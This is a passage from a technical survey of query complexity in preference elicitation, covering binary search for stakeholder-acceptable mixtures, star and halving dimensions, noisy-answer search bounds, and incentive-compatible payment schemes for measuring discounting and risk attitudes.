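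The coefficient of A is 0 by definition, and the coefficient of B is 1/(5/8) = 1.6. For C, the formula gives (1 − (2/5) × 1.6)/(1 − 2/5) = 0.6. These coefficients are her scores, shifted and rescaled so that A scores 0 and the threshold is 1. The table shows the results for all three stakeholders, where x_A, x_B and x_C are the shares of versions A, B and C.

| Stakeholder | Scores for A, B and C | Threshold | Turning points | She accepts when |
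|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6 | 1/2 A with C; all B with C | 2x_A + x_B ≥ 1 |
| 2 | 0.2, 1.0, 0.5 | 0.7 | 5/8 B with A; 2/5 B with C | 1.6x_B + 0.6x_C ≥ 1 |
| 3 | 0.2, 0.2, 1.0 | 0.3 | 1/8 C with A; 1/8 C with B | 8x_C ≥ 1 |

None of the versions satisfies everyone on its own, but a mixture of 25 percent A, 60 percent B and 15 percent C does.

The algorithm finds each turning point exactly because all scores and thresholds are multiples of ε, here 0.1. Each turning point is therefore a fraction with a denominator of at most 1/ε, and any two different fractions of this kind are at least ε² apart. The search can stop once the interval is no longer than ε²/2. For the turning point 2/5, eight questions narrow the interval to between 0.3984 and 0.4023, and 2/5 is the only fraction in it with a denominator of 10 or less.

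Each stakeholder thus answers 3 + 2 × 8 = 19 questions. With m options there are m − 1 searches, so the total is of order m log(1/ε), as stated earlier. To prove the matching lower bound, Teh and Goldberg construct stakeholders with different boundaries. With three options and ε = 0.1 there are 99 such stakeholders, so telling them apart takes at least 7 questions.

Without the assumption about multiples of ε, the developer can't be sure of finding a mixture that everyone accepts, even with two options and two stakeholders. One stakeholder may require option 1's share to be at least t, and the other may require it to be at most t. Only a share of exactly t satisfies both, and a finite number of yes-or-no answers isn't enough to identify an arbitrary real number. If the scores and thresholds have been rounded, each to within ε of its true value, a mixture that meets the rounded thresholds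 under the rounded scores falls short of any true threshold by at most 2ε.

### Finding a mixture without learning every boundary

Learning all three boundaries takes 57 questions. A computer can then find a mixture that everyone accepts, if one exists. Choo and colleagues also give a method that learns a stakeholder's boundary only after she rejects a proposal. Each proposal has the largest share of A that the known boundaries allow. If several mixtures tie, the method proposes the one with the most B.

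In the example, the developer first proposes A alone. Stakeholder 1 accepts and stakeholder 2 rejects, so he learns stakeholder 2's boundary. He then proposes 37.5 percent A and 62.5 percent B. Stakeholder 1 accepts but stakeholder 3 rejects, so he learns stakeholder 3's boundary. The third proposal, about 30 percent A, 58 percent B and 12.5 percent C, satisfies everyone. He has asked 43 questions in total and never learned stakeholder 1's boundary.

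In the worst case, the method saves no questions and requires up to about n²/2 extra ones to check proposals with n stakeholders. The developer has to ask every stakeholder at least one question before declaring a mixture acceptable to all, since anyone he skips might reject every mixture. The logarithm is also unavoidable. Suppose there are as many stakeholders as options, each requires a minimum share for a different option, and the minimums add up to 1. Then only one mixture satisfies everyone. With three options and ε = 0.1, there are 36 possibilities for this mixture, so the developer needs at least 6 questions.

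Sometimes no mixture satisfies everyone. In the chatbot example, a regulator who allows harmful replies to only 0.3 percent of risky prompts requires the strict version to make up at least 87.5 percent of the mixture. A hospital that tolerates refusals of 9 percent of harmless requests accepts at most 70 percent. Teh and Goldberg then look for the mixture that the fewest stakeholders reject. The developer needs only the boundaries for this, but even when he knows them all, no polynomial-time algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the smallest number of rejections on every instance unless P = NP.

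If there are too many stakeholders to ask, he should choose a random sample. The sample size needed for an error of, say, 5 percent of all stakeholders does not depend on how many there are. If he instead chooses K of the n stakeholders by a fixed rule, up to n − K more stakeholders than necessary may reject the result.

### Boundaries without distances

Counting rejections treats a near miss like a gross violation. In their other paper, Teh and Goldberg therefore minimize how far the chosen mixture falls short of the stakeholders' requirements. They can't use the shortfall in each stakeholder's own score, because two stakeholders who answer every question the same way can have different shortfalls. Suppose one stakeholder scores two options 1 and 0 with a threshold of 1/2, and another scores them 1 and 1/2 with a threshold of 3/4. Both accept a mixture exactly when option 1 has a share of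 at least half, but when its share is 0.3, the first stakeholder's score falls short by 0.2 and the second's by 0.1.

The paper instead measures the distance from the rejected mixture to the boundary, which is the same for both. A stakeholder's answers determine this distance for every mixture if some option exceeds her threshold or if she rejects only one option. The difficult case is when she rejects at least two options and every option she accepts exactly meets the threshold.

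Suppose she accepts version A alone and no mixture that contains any B or C. Her boundary is then a line that touches the triangle only at corner A, and many such lines lead to the same answers. Her scores for A, B and C might be 1, 0 and 0.5, or 1, 0.5 and 0, with a threshold of 1 in both cases. A mixture of half A and half B is 0.71 from the boundary with the first set of scores and 0.35 with the second. This case describes anyone who requires that the developer never use certain versions.

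Teh and Goldberg suggest planning for the largest distance that fits a stakeholder's answers, which is the distance to the nearest mixture she accepts. If the aim is to minimize the average distance over all stakeholders, the resulting loss is at most √2 times the fraction of stakeholders whose distances remain unknown. No method based on accept-or-reject answers can guarantee a loss less than 1/24 of that bound, even with unlimited questions.

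Similarly, choices in the discounted utility model reveal an agent's exchange rates between periods but not how strongly she feels about any of the payoffs.

### Intervals and the cost of hunting

In all the searches so far, each answer tells the analyst which direction to search next. In some simple families, the answers don't do this. Suppose an agent likes tea only if the share of milk in it is between a and b, and any other cup is worth no more to her than no tea. The analyst offers her a choice between a cup with milk share x and no tea. If she chooses no tea, he learns that x is outside her range, but not whether the cup has too much milk or too little.

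Once she accepts a cup, he can find each end of the range by binary search. Finding that first cup can take many more questions. If he knows that the range is at least 0.1 wide, he can try 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on until she accepts. He then needs at most 21 questions in total to find both ends to within 0.001. If the range may be as narrow as 0.01, he may need 105 questions, nearly all of them to find a cup she will accept.

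The same difficulty arises if the learner only wants to predict the agent's choices. He can ignore a range whose probability is below ε, but he has to rule out every range that is slightly more likely. Wang and Dughmi use this argument to show that intervals require on the order of 1/ε questions, even when the learner can design the questions freely.

Offering her two cups would not help much, because she is indifferent between any two that she dislikes. If she instead preferred whichever cup was closer to her favourite share of milk, he could tell from her choice between two bad cups whether to try more milk or less, as with the agents in the previous section who rank options by distance. The search fails because all refused cups are equally bad in this family, not because the family has two parameters.

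### The star number

When the analyst has to choose his questions from a pool, the family's star number determines whether a logarithmic number of questions is enough. The star number is the largest s for which there are s pairs, one base agent, and s other agents who each disagree with the base agent on exactly one of the pairs, a different one for each agent. If s can be arbitrarily large, the star number is infinite.

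Two-period offers with a single threshold have a star number of 2. If the base agent's threshold lies between two offers, moving it past either offer changes her answer to that offer alone. With three offers, at least two lie on the same side of the threshold, and moving it far enough to change her answer to the farther one also changes her answer to the nearer one.

The hundred three-period pairs described earlier, in which each exponential agent chooses the single payment exactly once, produce a much larger star. We leave out one pair, and the base agent is someone who chooses the single payment in that pair and so turns it down in the other 99. For each of those 99 pairs, another agent disagrees with her on that pair and agrees on the other 98, so the star number is at least 99. Narrower intervals make the star number as large as we like.

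Wang and Dughmi cite a theorem by Hanneke and Yang on infinite families. A pool learner needs on the order of log(1/ε) labels if the family's star number is finite, and 1/ε in the worst case if it is infinite. When the analyst can write his own questions, the star number no longer determines whether a family is hard to learn. Intervals, half-planes and exponential discounting over three or more periods all have infinite star numbers, but only intervals remain hard.

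The stakeholder with three options is an example of the half-plane case. The developer may need 99 questions for a pool of 100 mixtures along a curve, the difficult case described earlier. If he can choose the mixtures himself, he can use LearnHyperplane with ε = 0.01 to determine her whole boundary in 33 questions.

Wang and Dughmi prove directly that composed questions are enough for half-planes. If several points have the same label, so does every point in the region they enclose. The learner first finds a centre point such that any half-plane containing it also contains at least a third of the unlabelled points. It then draws a square around all the points and asks about the four corners. If three corners agree, the triangle between them contains the centre and at least a third of the points, and the learner knows the labels of all the points inside it.

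Otherwise, the learner asks about the centre and the midpoints of two opposite sides. With the axes suitably chosen, these seven answers always settle at least a twelfth of the points. At this rate, 1,000 points take at most 560 questions and a million take at most 1,113. These totals are far from the best possible, but they grow only logarithmically with the number of points.

### Is halving the only way?

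The star number doesn't work for composed questions, so Wang and Dughmi looked for a replacement. They first tried the number of questions needed to check a proposed set of labels, which for pools is equivalent to the star number. But they found a family in which checking takes two questions and learning takes on the order of 1/ε.

Each member of this family has a number, a height that rises slightly with the number, and a bump in one of k positions. The bump moves to the next position each time the number goes up by one. Because the height rises with the number, two questions about height are enough to confirm a guess. The test points lie at the k positions, so the learner has to find the bump. Trying the positions one by one takes about k questions. Binary search on the height can find the number, but there are k × 2^k possible numbers, so this takes slightly more than k questions. Combining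 the two methods still takes on the order of k questions.

The second candidate, the synthesized halving dimension, generalizes the step that makes binary search work. For any sample of m points and any set of parameters that are still possible, it is the number of questions, fixed in advance, that always suffice to eliminate at least half of the remaining ways to label the sample. For a single threshold, one question is enough. For the tea drinker, each refusal may eliminate only one possibility, so the number grows in proportion to m. If the halving dimension stays below some constant as m grows, the learner can find all m labels with on the order of log m questions, which is the condition given in the previous section for reaching a small prediction error quickly.

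Wang and Dughmi conjecture the converse, that if a learner can always find a family's labels with on the order of log m questions, then the family has a bounded halving dimension. They prove this only when the number of questions is nearly optimal. If log₂ m + B questions are enough for every m, the halving dimension is at most 2^(B+2) − 1.

Exponential discounting meets this stricter condition. Ignoring ties, the search among roots in the previous section takes at most log₂ m + log₂ T + 1 questions, so B is log₂ T + 1 and the halving dimension is at most 8T − 1. The number of periods therefore limits how many questions, all written in advance, the analyst might need to halve the possibilities.

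For finite families, the search can start slowly. Suppose an agent likes exactly one dish, which is on the menu of one of ten restaurants, and each menu has 1,024 dishes. The analyst can offer her a platter from one restaurant at a time, and she accepts it only if it contains her dish. He can find the restaurant with at most ten questions, and then the dish with ten more by offering platters that each contain half the menu. But at first, a refusal eliminates at most a tenth of the 10,240 possibilities, so he may need five questions to eliminate half of them. With n restaurants and 2^n dishes on each menu, the number of questions needed to eliminate half the possibilities grows in proportion to n, and so does the total number of questions.

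This does not refute the conjecture, which concerns infinite families. Combining the examples for every n into one infinite family doesn't refute it either, because a sample can then include one dish from each of m separate examples. The label of one dish can't be inferred from the others, so finding all the labels takes on the order of m questions instead of log m. A counterexample would have to be an infinite family that an analyst can learn with a logarithmic number of questions even though his early questions may eliminate very little.

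## Answers that are wrong by chance

Every search so far assumes that each answer is correct. Suppose the agent with δ = 0.83 misreads the first offer and takes $50 in period 1 instead of $100 in period 2. The analyst concludes that δ is below 0.5 and never offers more than $50 again. The agent answers the next six questions correctly, choosing the $100 every time, and the analyst ends with a range from 0.492 to 0.5. Six identical answers should make him suspicious, but binary search never returns to a part of the range it has discarded.

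If each answer is wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the others, all seven are right 48 percent of the time. After a wrong answer, the correct ones that follow move the estimate towards the value tested by the question she got wrong, so the final error is roughly the distance between that value and δ. This error is 0.33 for a mistake on the first question, 0.08 on the second and 0.01 on the seventh.

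Buyukkalayci, Karakas and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Binary Search via Overlapping Partitions*, trace the problem to the strict division into halves, so they let the two parts overlap. If the analyst keeps 60 percent of the range after each answer, a wrong answer does not rule out the true δ when it is close to the tested value, but he needs about 36 percent more questions. The overlap would not have helped after the $50 offer, because he would have kept only the values from 0 to 0.6.

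### A constant error rate

In the simplest model, every answer is wrong with the same probability p, below one half, however easy the question is. The analyst can then repeat each question and take the majority answer. With p = 0.1, a majority of three answers is wrong 2.8 percent of the time and a majority of five 0.9 percent. Asking seven questions five times each takes 35 answers, and all seven majorities are right 94 percent of the time.

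A longer search needs more reliable majorities, since one wrong majority is enough to send it the wrong way. According to a bound in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009), if the analyst asks each of k questions R times, all the majorities are right with probability at least 1 − k × e^(−R(1/2 − p)²). R therefore has to grow as log k. Since k is about log(1/ε), the total number of answers, kR, grows as log(1/ε) × log log(1/ε).

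He can save answers by stopping each question as soon as one option is far enough ahead. Gu and Xu (2023) analyse this rule in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*. With p = 0.1, each answer multiplies the odds for the chosen option by 9. A lead of three answers gives odds of 729 to 1 and takes fewer than four answers to reach on average. Seven questions then take about 26 answers, and the whole search fails less than 1 percent of the time.

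Repeating a question helps only if the errors are independent. A person who remembers her previous answer will probably repeat it, even if it was a mistake. The analyst can partly get around this by changing the stakes, since $50 against $100 and $64 against $128 test the same discount factor. But repetition will not help if the person misunderstands the offers in the same way each time.

### Asking at the median

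A better method never discards any value of δ. The analyst starts with a uniform probability distribution over δ and always tests the current median. After each answer, he multiplies the probability density by 2(1 − p) on the side the answer supports and by 2p on the other side. With p = 0.1, these factors are 1.8 and 0.2.

Suppose the agent again takes the $50 by mistake and then answers correctly.

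| Question | b offered in period 1 | Her choice | Probability that δ is above 0.5, after her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50.00 | b (wrong) | 0.10 |
| 2 | $27.78 | $100 in period 2 | 0.18 |
| 3 | $40.12 | $100 in period 2 | 0.32 |
| 4 | $46.98 | $100 in period 2 | 0.58 |

The fifth offer is $57.13, so the search is back in the correct half. The mistake made the search a few questions longer but did not ruin the estimate.

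According to *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015), the method goes back to Horstein, who wanted to send a number over an unreliable channel. The sender sees what has arrived and always reports whether the number is above or below the receiver's current median. Waeber and colleagues later proved that the expected distance between the estimate and the truth falls exponentially with the number of questions.

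Horstein's setting also shows how many answers are necessary. The agent's parameter is the message, and each question is one use of the channel, a parallel that *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) draws for noisy search in general. An error-free answer carries one bit of information. An answer that is wrong with probability p carries at most 1 − H(p) bits, the capacity of the channel, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

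| Error rate p | Bits per answer | Answers needed to replace one error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.029 | 34 |
| 0.45 | 0.0072 | 138 |

The analyst needs about log₂(1/(2ε)) / (1 − H(p)) answers, plus some more to make failure unlikely. This number still grows logarithmically in 1/ε, but with an error rate of 10 percent, each extra decimal place takes about six answers instead of three or four.

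Gu and Xu determined the exact leading terms. If the analyst wants to find the right one of n cells with failure probability η, the average number of answers he needs is

(1 − η) log₂ n/(1 − H(p)) + 2 log₂(1/η)/((1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p)),

up to a factor that tends to 1 as n grows. No method can do better, and they give one that does as well. For p = 0.1, halving the failure probability costs only about 0.8 of an answer.

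This formula leaves out terms that matter for small searches, where an older bound by Burnashev and Zigangirov is more useful. It guarantees an average of at most (log₂ n + log₂(1/η) + log₂((1 − p)/p))/(1 − H(p)) answers. The table compares it with repeating each question until one option leads by three answers, when the error rate is 10 percent and the search may fail up to 5 percent of the time.

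| Accuracy ε | Questions with perfect answers | Average answers, repeating until a lead of three | Average answers, Burnashev and Zigangirov's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 | 22 | at most 25 |
| 0.001 | 9 | 34 | at most 31 |
| 0.000001 | 19 | 71 | at most 50 |

At the accuracy an economist is likely to want, repetition does about as well as the better method is guaranteed to do.

### Errors that grow near indifference

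A constant error rate is hard to believe here. It implies that the agent is as likely to choose $1 now over $100 next year as she is to confuse two offers a cent apart. Choice models usually assume that errors become more common as the options get closer in value. In the logit model, if one option is worth x dollars more to her than the other, she chooses the worse one with probability

1/(1 + e^(x/σ)),

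where σ is the scale of the noise. At x = 0, this is one half.

Suppose σ is $2, with all values in period-1 dollars. The $100 in period 2 is worth $83 to the agent with δ = 0.83. She is almost never wrong on the first question, at $50. She is wrong 2 percent of the time at $75, 9.5 percent at $87.50 and 29 percent at $81.25. By the sixth question, at $82.81, she is wrong 48 percent of the time, so the analyst learns almost nothing from her answer.

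With graded noise, wrong answers are less likely on the early questions, where they would do the most damage. Ordinary binary search therefore still brings the analyst quickly to within a few dollars of the indifference point, but getting closer is harder.

An example with two agents shows how much harder this is. Their discount factors differ by slightly more than 2ε, so no single estimate is within ε of both, and the analyst has to tell them apart. If he offers a choice between b in period 1 and ρ in period 2, the later payment is worth about 2ρε more to one agent than to the other, whatever b is. Their log odds of choosing it therefore differ by about 2ρε/σ.

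The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how strongly one answer favours the true agent over the other on average. For logit answers, it is at most one eighth of the squared difference in log-odds, which here is ρ²ε²/(2σ²). Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, use a standard result that a procedure with failure probability η must accumulate a total divergence of at least ln(1/(2.4η)). The analyst therefore needs, on average, at least

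2σ² ln(1/(2.4η))/(ρ²ε²)

answers, however cleverly he chooses b. With σ = $2, ρ = $100 and η = 0.05, that is 17 answers for ε = 0.01, about 1,700 for ε = 0.001 and about 170,000 for ε = 0.0001. Each extra decimal place multiplies the number by 100, where perfect answers would have added three or four questions.

A number of answers on the order of 1/ε² is also sufficient. If the analyst knows σ and repeats an offer close to the indifference point, he can estimate δ from how often she takes the $100. With about 62 answers, he has a 95 percent chance of being within 0.01 of δ.

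The choice of periods matters more than it did with perfect answers. Suppose he offers $100 in period 6 instead of period 2, still against b in period 1. The later payment is worth 100δ⁵, which near δ = 0.83 changes 2.4 times as fast with δ as 100δ does. If the noise stays at $2, he needs only about a sixth as many answers to estimate δ with the same precision.

The same effect makes very impatient hyperbolic agents much harder to measure. Near α = 10, the exchange rate between periods 1 and 2 changes only 1/121 as fast as α does. With noisy answers, the number of questions grows with the square of this factor of 121, rather than with its logarithm as it did with perfect answers. With $2 of noise and $100 at stake, finding α to within 0.01 takes at least about 250,000 answers, while finding ln(1 + α) to within 0.01 takes about 2,000.

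### Searching when the form of the noise is unknown

The analyst may not know that the errors follow the logit model. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, study a search problem with much weaker assumptions, which Karp and Kleinberg posed in 2007. The searcher has a row of n coins whose unknown probabilities of landing heads never fall from one coin to the next, and has to find a place where the probability crosses a target to within some margin κ. For the analyst, each coin is an amount b, heads means that the agent takes it, and the target is one half. Finding the dose of a poison that kills half of a population is another example of the problem.

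Gretta and Price's algorithm begins with a median search that treats every coin's probability as exactly κ above or below one half. The true probabilities may be quite different, so the distribution need not settle on the right answer. However, a fair share of the search's questions must still fall inside the acceptable zone. Let C be the capacity of a channel with error rate 1/2 − κ. Each question outside the zone raises the logarithm of the probability on the crossing point by at least C on average, and each question inside the zone lowers it by at most 5C. Since a probability can't exceed 1, enough questions must fall inside the zone to offset the increases from those outside.

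The algorithm then sorts the places it has visited and picks a few at regular intervals, at least one of which is likely to be acceptable. It uses a second, much smaller search and some direct tests to find an acceptable one. In total, it needs about log₂ n/C answers plus smaller terms, and Gretta and Price prove that the leading term is the best possible.

For small κ, C is about 2κ²/ln 2. In the discounting example, an offer a dollar away from the indifference point gives a κ of about 0.12. With 100 possible offers a dollar apart, the leading term is about 150 answers, compared with the 62 that were enough for an analyst who knew the noise exactly.

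In general, κ shrinks in proportion to ε when the stakes are fixed, so this bound grows as (1/ε²) × log(1/ε). *Accelerated Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Inclusions with Fixed Queries* (2026) includes a lemma showing that the extra logarithm is necessary for agents who are barely better than chance on every question, even the easy ones. If there are M cells and every answer is right with probability 1/2 + 1/(8M), finding the correct cell takes on the order of M² log M answers. Logit agents are easier because they answer reliably far from the indifference point. Gretta and Price's algorithm doesn't adapt to easier cases, and they leave that problem open.

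They also ran simulations with κ = 0.1. In some, every coin's probability was exactly 0.1 above or below the target. In others, the coins below the target were closer to it than those above, or the probability rose gradually over a long stretch. Their algorithm needed fewer flips than repetition once there were more than about 1,000 coins, and with a billion coins repetition needed 2.3 times as many. Repetition needed fewer flips than both of Karp and Kleinberg's algorithms, although the number of flips theirs need grows more slowly in theory. With 1,000 coins, one of them needed more than 2.9 million flips, while the other methods needed fewer than 6,000. An analyst choosing among a few hundred amounts therefore has little reason to use anything more elaborate than repetition.

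### Raising the stakes

The lower bound for logit answers contains ρ² as well as ε². If the analyst makes ρ ten times larger whenever he wants ε to be ten times smaller, the changes cancel. Larger stakes might therefore let the number of questions grow only logarithmically in 1/ε again, although they made no difference to that number when answers were perfect.

The analyst can use overlapping ranges to turn this into a procedure. Suppose the remaining range of δ has length L. He tests its midpoint, but after each answer he discards only the outer quarter on the side the answer rules out. A wrong answer then does harm only if δ lies in that quarter, at least L/4 from the tested value, where the two options differ by at least ρL/4 dollars. To keep the error rate there at or below 10 percent, they must differ by at least σ ln 9, or $4.39 when σ is $2. For that σ, he should set ρ to about $17.60/L.

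He starts with stakes of about $18 and raises them as the range shrinks, to $880 when the range is 0.02 long and $8,800 when it is 0.002 long. The search takes 2.4 times as many steps as halving, and he repeats each question to correct the remaining errors. The number of answers grows only slightly faster than log(1/ε), while the stakes grow as 1/ε.

Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, explain the escape with a lower bound on the information in an answer. Like Jamieson and Nowak, they assume that users rank items by distance. The bound depends on the reliability of the comparison multiplied by the spread of the remaining candidates, and it approaches one bit as this product grows. The spread shrinks as the search narrows, so comparisons have to become more reliable to keep the bound from falling.

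The argument depends on σ staying at $2 whatever the stakes. It is hard to believe that an agent who often confuses $81 with $83 would choose correctly 99 percent of the time between options worth $830,000 and $830,009 to her, as a constant σ implies. People seem more likely to misjudge values by a fixed percentage. Multiplying both payments by 1,000 would then multiply the noise by 1,000 too, so the error rate would stay the same and the analyst would still need on the order of 1/ε² answers.

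Researchers who model comparisons disagree about this assumption. Canal and colleagues consider three versions. With constant noise, comparisons become more reliable as the items get farther apart. With normalised noise, distance makes no difference, and in the third version, reliability falls with distance. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, point out that constant noise leads an algorithm to choose items that are far apart. They argue that people answer most confidently at some intermediate distance, because very similar items are hard to tell apart and very different ones have too little in common to compare. In their own model, the noise in judging an item grows in proportion to the quantity being judged. If the same rule applied to sums of money, it would entirely cancel the benefit of higher stakes.

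Escaping the problem by raising the stakes also requires utility to be linear in money. If the agent values money by its square root, stakes 100 times larger make the difference in utility only 10 times larger, so the stakes have to grow as 1/ε². If she values a payment of x dollars at ln(1 + x), it takes about 10²⁰ dollars to give her ten times the utility of $100. Raising the stakes may improve the analyst's accuracy somewhat over a modest range of sums, but it can't be relied on to restore the logarithmic rate.

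### Noisy comparisons of several attributes

When options have several attributes, it may not be possible to raise the stakes. In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) consider agents who value an option by a weighted sum of its m attributes. Each attribute is a number between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. If every answer is correct, finding all the weights by binary search takes on the order of m log(√m/ε) questions, much like the search for free discount weights.

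When answers can be wrong by chance, the algorithm asks each question many times. If a large majority of the answers agree, it halves the range. If the answers are almost evenly split, it stops searching in that direction, because a close split means that the two options are nearly equal in value and the search has found the boundary.

The number of repeats depends on p₀, the probability of a correct answer when the options differ in value by ε/√(m − 1). The paper's Theorem 10 gives a bound of order log(1/η)/(p₀ − 1/2)². For logit noise with a scale of 1, p₀ − 1/2 is about ε/(4√(m − 1)), so the bound is of order m/ε². The proof of Corollary 11 gives √m/ε, which is too small. The theorem's proof also omits a factor of about m log(√m/ε) for the number of different questions. With both errors corrected, the number of answers is still polynomial in m, 1/ε and log(1/η), so the corollary is true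 as stated.

Ge and colleagues also found that noise can help. If one option in every pair is better on all attributes, an agent who makes no mistakes always chooses it, and her answers reveal nothing about her weights. An agent with logit noise sometimes chooses the worse option, and how often she does so shows how much the difference matters to her.

The same is true of discounting. If the agent with σ = $2 chooses $100 in a year over $80 now 82 percent of the time, the later payment must be worth $3 more to her, so δ is 0.83. The analyst can thus infer the strength of her preferences from how often she chooses each option, which is never possible when her choices are free of error. But the analyst has to know σ. If it were $4, the same 82 percent would imply a difference of $6 and a δ of 0.86.

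Searching one attribute at a time is preferable in theory when answers are perfect, but it can perform badly when answers contain errors. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on simulated agents with six attributes. Ge and colleagues' one-attribute-at-a-time search was among the fastest without noise, but its error grew the most when the agents began to misjudge close comparisons.

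Zilberstein and colleagues' own method first narrows down all the weights together with central cuts, much as marketing researchers do. It then works through a fine grid of candidates and eliminates those that can't be best. Without noise, it needed nearly as few questions as Ge and colleagues' search, and with noise, its error was 30 percent smaller. When they used it with 26 people, it took about 40 questions per person. Participants could answer that two options were too close to call, so they didn't have to guess on the hardest questions.

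An analyst who only wants to predict choices need not ask about those he can already predict. Zhao and Jun apply this idea to the comparisons people make when they help train language models. Their simpler algorithm always asks about the pair whose predicted winner is most in doubt. In one example, d pairs each depend on a separate unknown, and only one pair is nearly tied, with a difference of ε. A method designed to reduce all the uncertainties equally needs on the order of d/ε² answers, ignoring logarithmic factors. Theirs needs on the order of d + 1/ε², because it soon stops asking about the easy pairs.

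The 1/ε² remains because Zhao and Jun require every prediction to be right, including the one for the nearly tied pair. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) drops that requirement for rankings, allowing two items to appear in the wrong order if their values differ by less than ε. Its algorithms need only an upper limit on the variance of the noise, not the noise's exact form, and use close to the fewest answers possible. Learning from the top choice alone is harder than learning from full rankings, because top choices provide little information about items that seldom come first.

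## Answers given for gain

Economists usually pay each participant in an experiment according to one of her choices, and they explain the procedure beforehand. An agent who knows that later offers depend on her earlier answers may therefore give a false answer to get better offers.

Suppose an agent with δ = 0.83 answers seven questions, each a choice between $100 in period 2 and an amount b in period 1, and the analyst then carries out one of her choices at random. If she answers truthfully, the average choice is worth $83.92 to her in period-1 money. She does better by turning down $87.50 and $93.75, although she prefers either amount to the later $100. The analyst then offers her $96.88, $95.31 and $94.53, and she takes all three. Her average rises to $88.39, and the analyst estimates δ as 0.94.

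If he paid only on the last question, she would gain even more by lying. She would hold out for the seventh offer, which would then be $99.22.

Echenique and Prasad call a method of asking questions incentive compatible if the agent can't gain more than a negligible amount by lying. They assume she can lie in any way, as long as her answers fit some member of the family.

### Price lists and certainty equivalents

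The first application is to attitudes towards risk, which economists often measure with a multiple price list. The analyst fixes a gamble, such as a coin flip that pays $80 or nothing, and the agent chooses between it and each of a series of rising sure amounts. The amount at which she is indifferent is her certainty equivalent. If she values x dollars at x^σ, a certainty equivalent of $30 means (30/80)^σ = 1/2, so σ is about 0.71. An agent who doesn't mind risk has a σ of 1 and a certainty equivalent of $40.

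Binary search finds the certainty equivalent with fewer questions than going through the whole list. Echenique and Prasad show how it fails with seven amounts, here $10, $20 and so on up to $70. The agent's certainty equivalent is the third amount, $30, and she takes the sure amount when indifferent. The analyst pays on one of the three questions, chosen at random.

| How she answers | Offers, in order | What she chooses | Sure amount worth as much to her as the random payment |
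|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfully | $40, $20, $30 | $40, the gamble, $30 | $33 |
| As if her certainty equivalent were $50 | $40, $60, $50 | the gamble, $60, $50 | $46 |

The dollar values in the last column assume that σ is 0.71, but the lie benefits anyone who prefers more money to less. She trades a one-in-three chance of $40 for equal chances of $50 and $60.

### Making the lie predictable

The remedy starts from a simpler search. The analyst offers the agent $10, then $20, and so on, until she chooses the money over the gamble. If she accepts the t-th amount, the analyst pays her that amount with probability pₜ and otherwise lets her play the gamble. Her payment thus depends only on which amount she accepts.

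She still has a reason to wait too long. If she stops at exactly $30, she gets something worth $30 whichever way the draw goes. If she waits for $40, she has some chance of receiving more than the gamble is worth to her. Echenique and Prasad leave this incentive in place but make the probabilities fall so steeply that waiting more than one step too long never benefits her, and the analyst corrects for that one step.

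The paper requires each probability to be less than Kℓ/(2M) times the one before, where ℓ is the gap between neighbouring amounts, K is the least utility that any agent in the family gains per extra dollar, and M is the largest difference in utility between the best and worst prizes. The paper defines K as a supremum over agents, but the proof needs the infimum because the condition must hold for the agent who gains the least utility from an extra dollar.

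To see why the condition works, suppose her certainty equivalent lies above one amount but not above the next, the t-th. Stopping before the t-th amount can only lose her money. If she stops at the (t+1)-th amount, her expected gain over the gamble is at least pₜ₊₁Kℓ, because that amount exceeds her certainty equivalent by at least ℓ. If she stops at any later amount, her expected gain is at most that amount's probability times M, which is less than pₜ₊₁Kℓ/2. She therefore stops at the t-th or (t+1)-th amount. If she stops at $40, the analyst knows that her certainty equivalent is between $20 and $40.

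Echenique and Prasad give a longer proof of this result, their Theorem 3.3. One step, Proposition 3.2, uses the smallest difference in payoff between any two reports. Some agents are indifferent between two reports, so that difference is zero and the proposition never applies, but the theorem holds without it.

The usual practice of paying on one of the questions asked, chosen at random, doesn't satisfy the condition because it makes pₜ equal to 1/t, which never falls by more than half in one step. With utility x^σ and eight amounts up to $80, every agent with a certainty equivalent of $20 or more would hold out for the full $80, so the analyst could not tell a cautious agent from one who doesn't mind risk.

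### What the steep probabilities cost

Utility rises by at least K per dollar over the whole range, so M is at least K times the range. With n amounts, Kℓ/(2M) is therefore at most 1/(2n). For eight amounts, each probability must be less than 1/16 of the one before, so the chance of receiving the eighth amount is below one in 268 million. The condition is stricter still for utility x^σ. K approaches zero as σ does, so no positive probabilities satisfy the condition unless the analyst can set a lower limit on σ.

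A much weaker condition is enough if the agent is risk-averse or neutral, so that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the last. Her gain over the gamble from the amount j steps beyond the (t+1)-th is then at most j + 1 times her gain from the (t+1)-th. If the probability falls by just over half at each step, it always falls faster than the gain grows. The eighth probability is then about 1/128 of the first, and the analyst needs no lower limit on σ.

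Even so, the probabilities become extremely small on a fine list. Echenique and Prasad's method uses 200 amounts to find the certainty equivalent to within 1 percent of the range. If the probability falls by just over half with each successive amount, the chance of being paid the hundredth is about 10^(−30). An agent whose certainty equivalent is in the middle of the range therefore has almost no material reason to choose one answer over the other.

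Binary search reduces the number of questions but doesn't change these probabilities. Echenique and Prasad extend their theorem to it in one sentence, which their published version repeats without a proof. They say that the same payment scheme works because the payments depended only on the last question. This is correct if the analyst pays according to the amount the agent reports. Reporting the t-th amount then gives her the same chance of the same payment, whichever questions he used to reach it, so her best report doesn't change.

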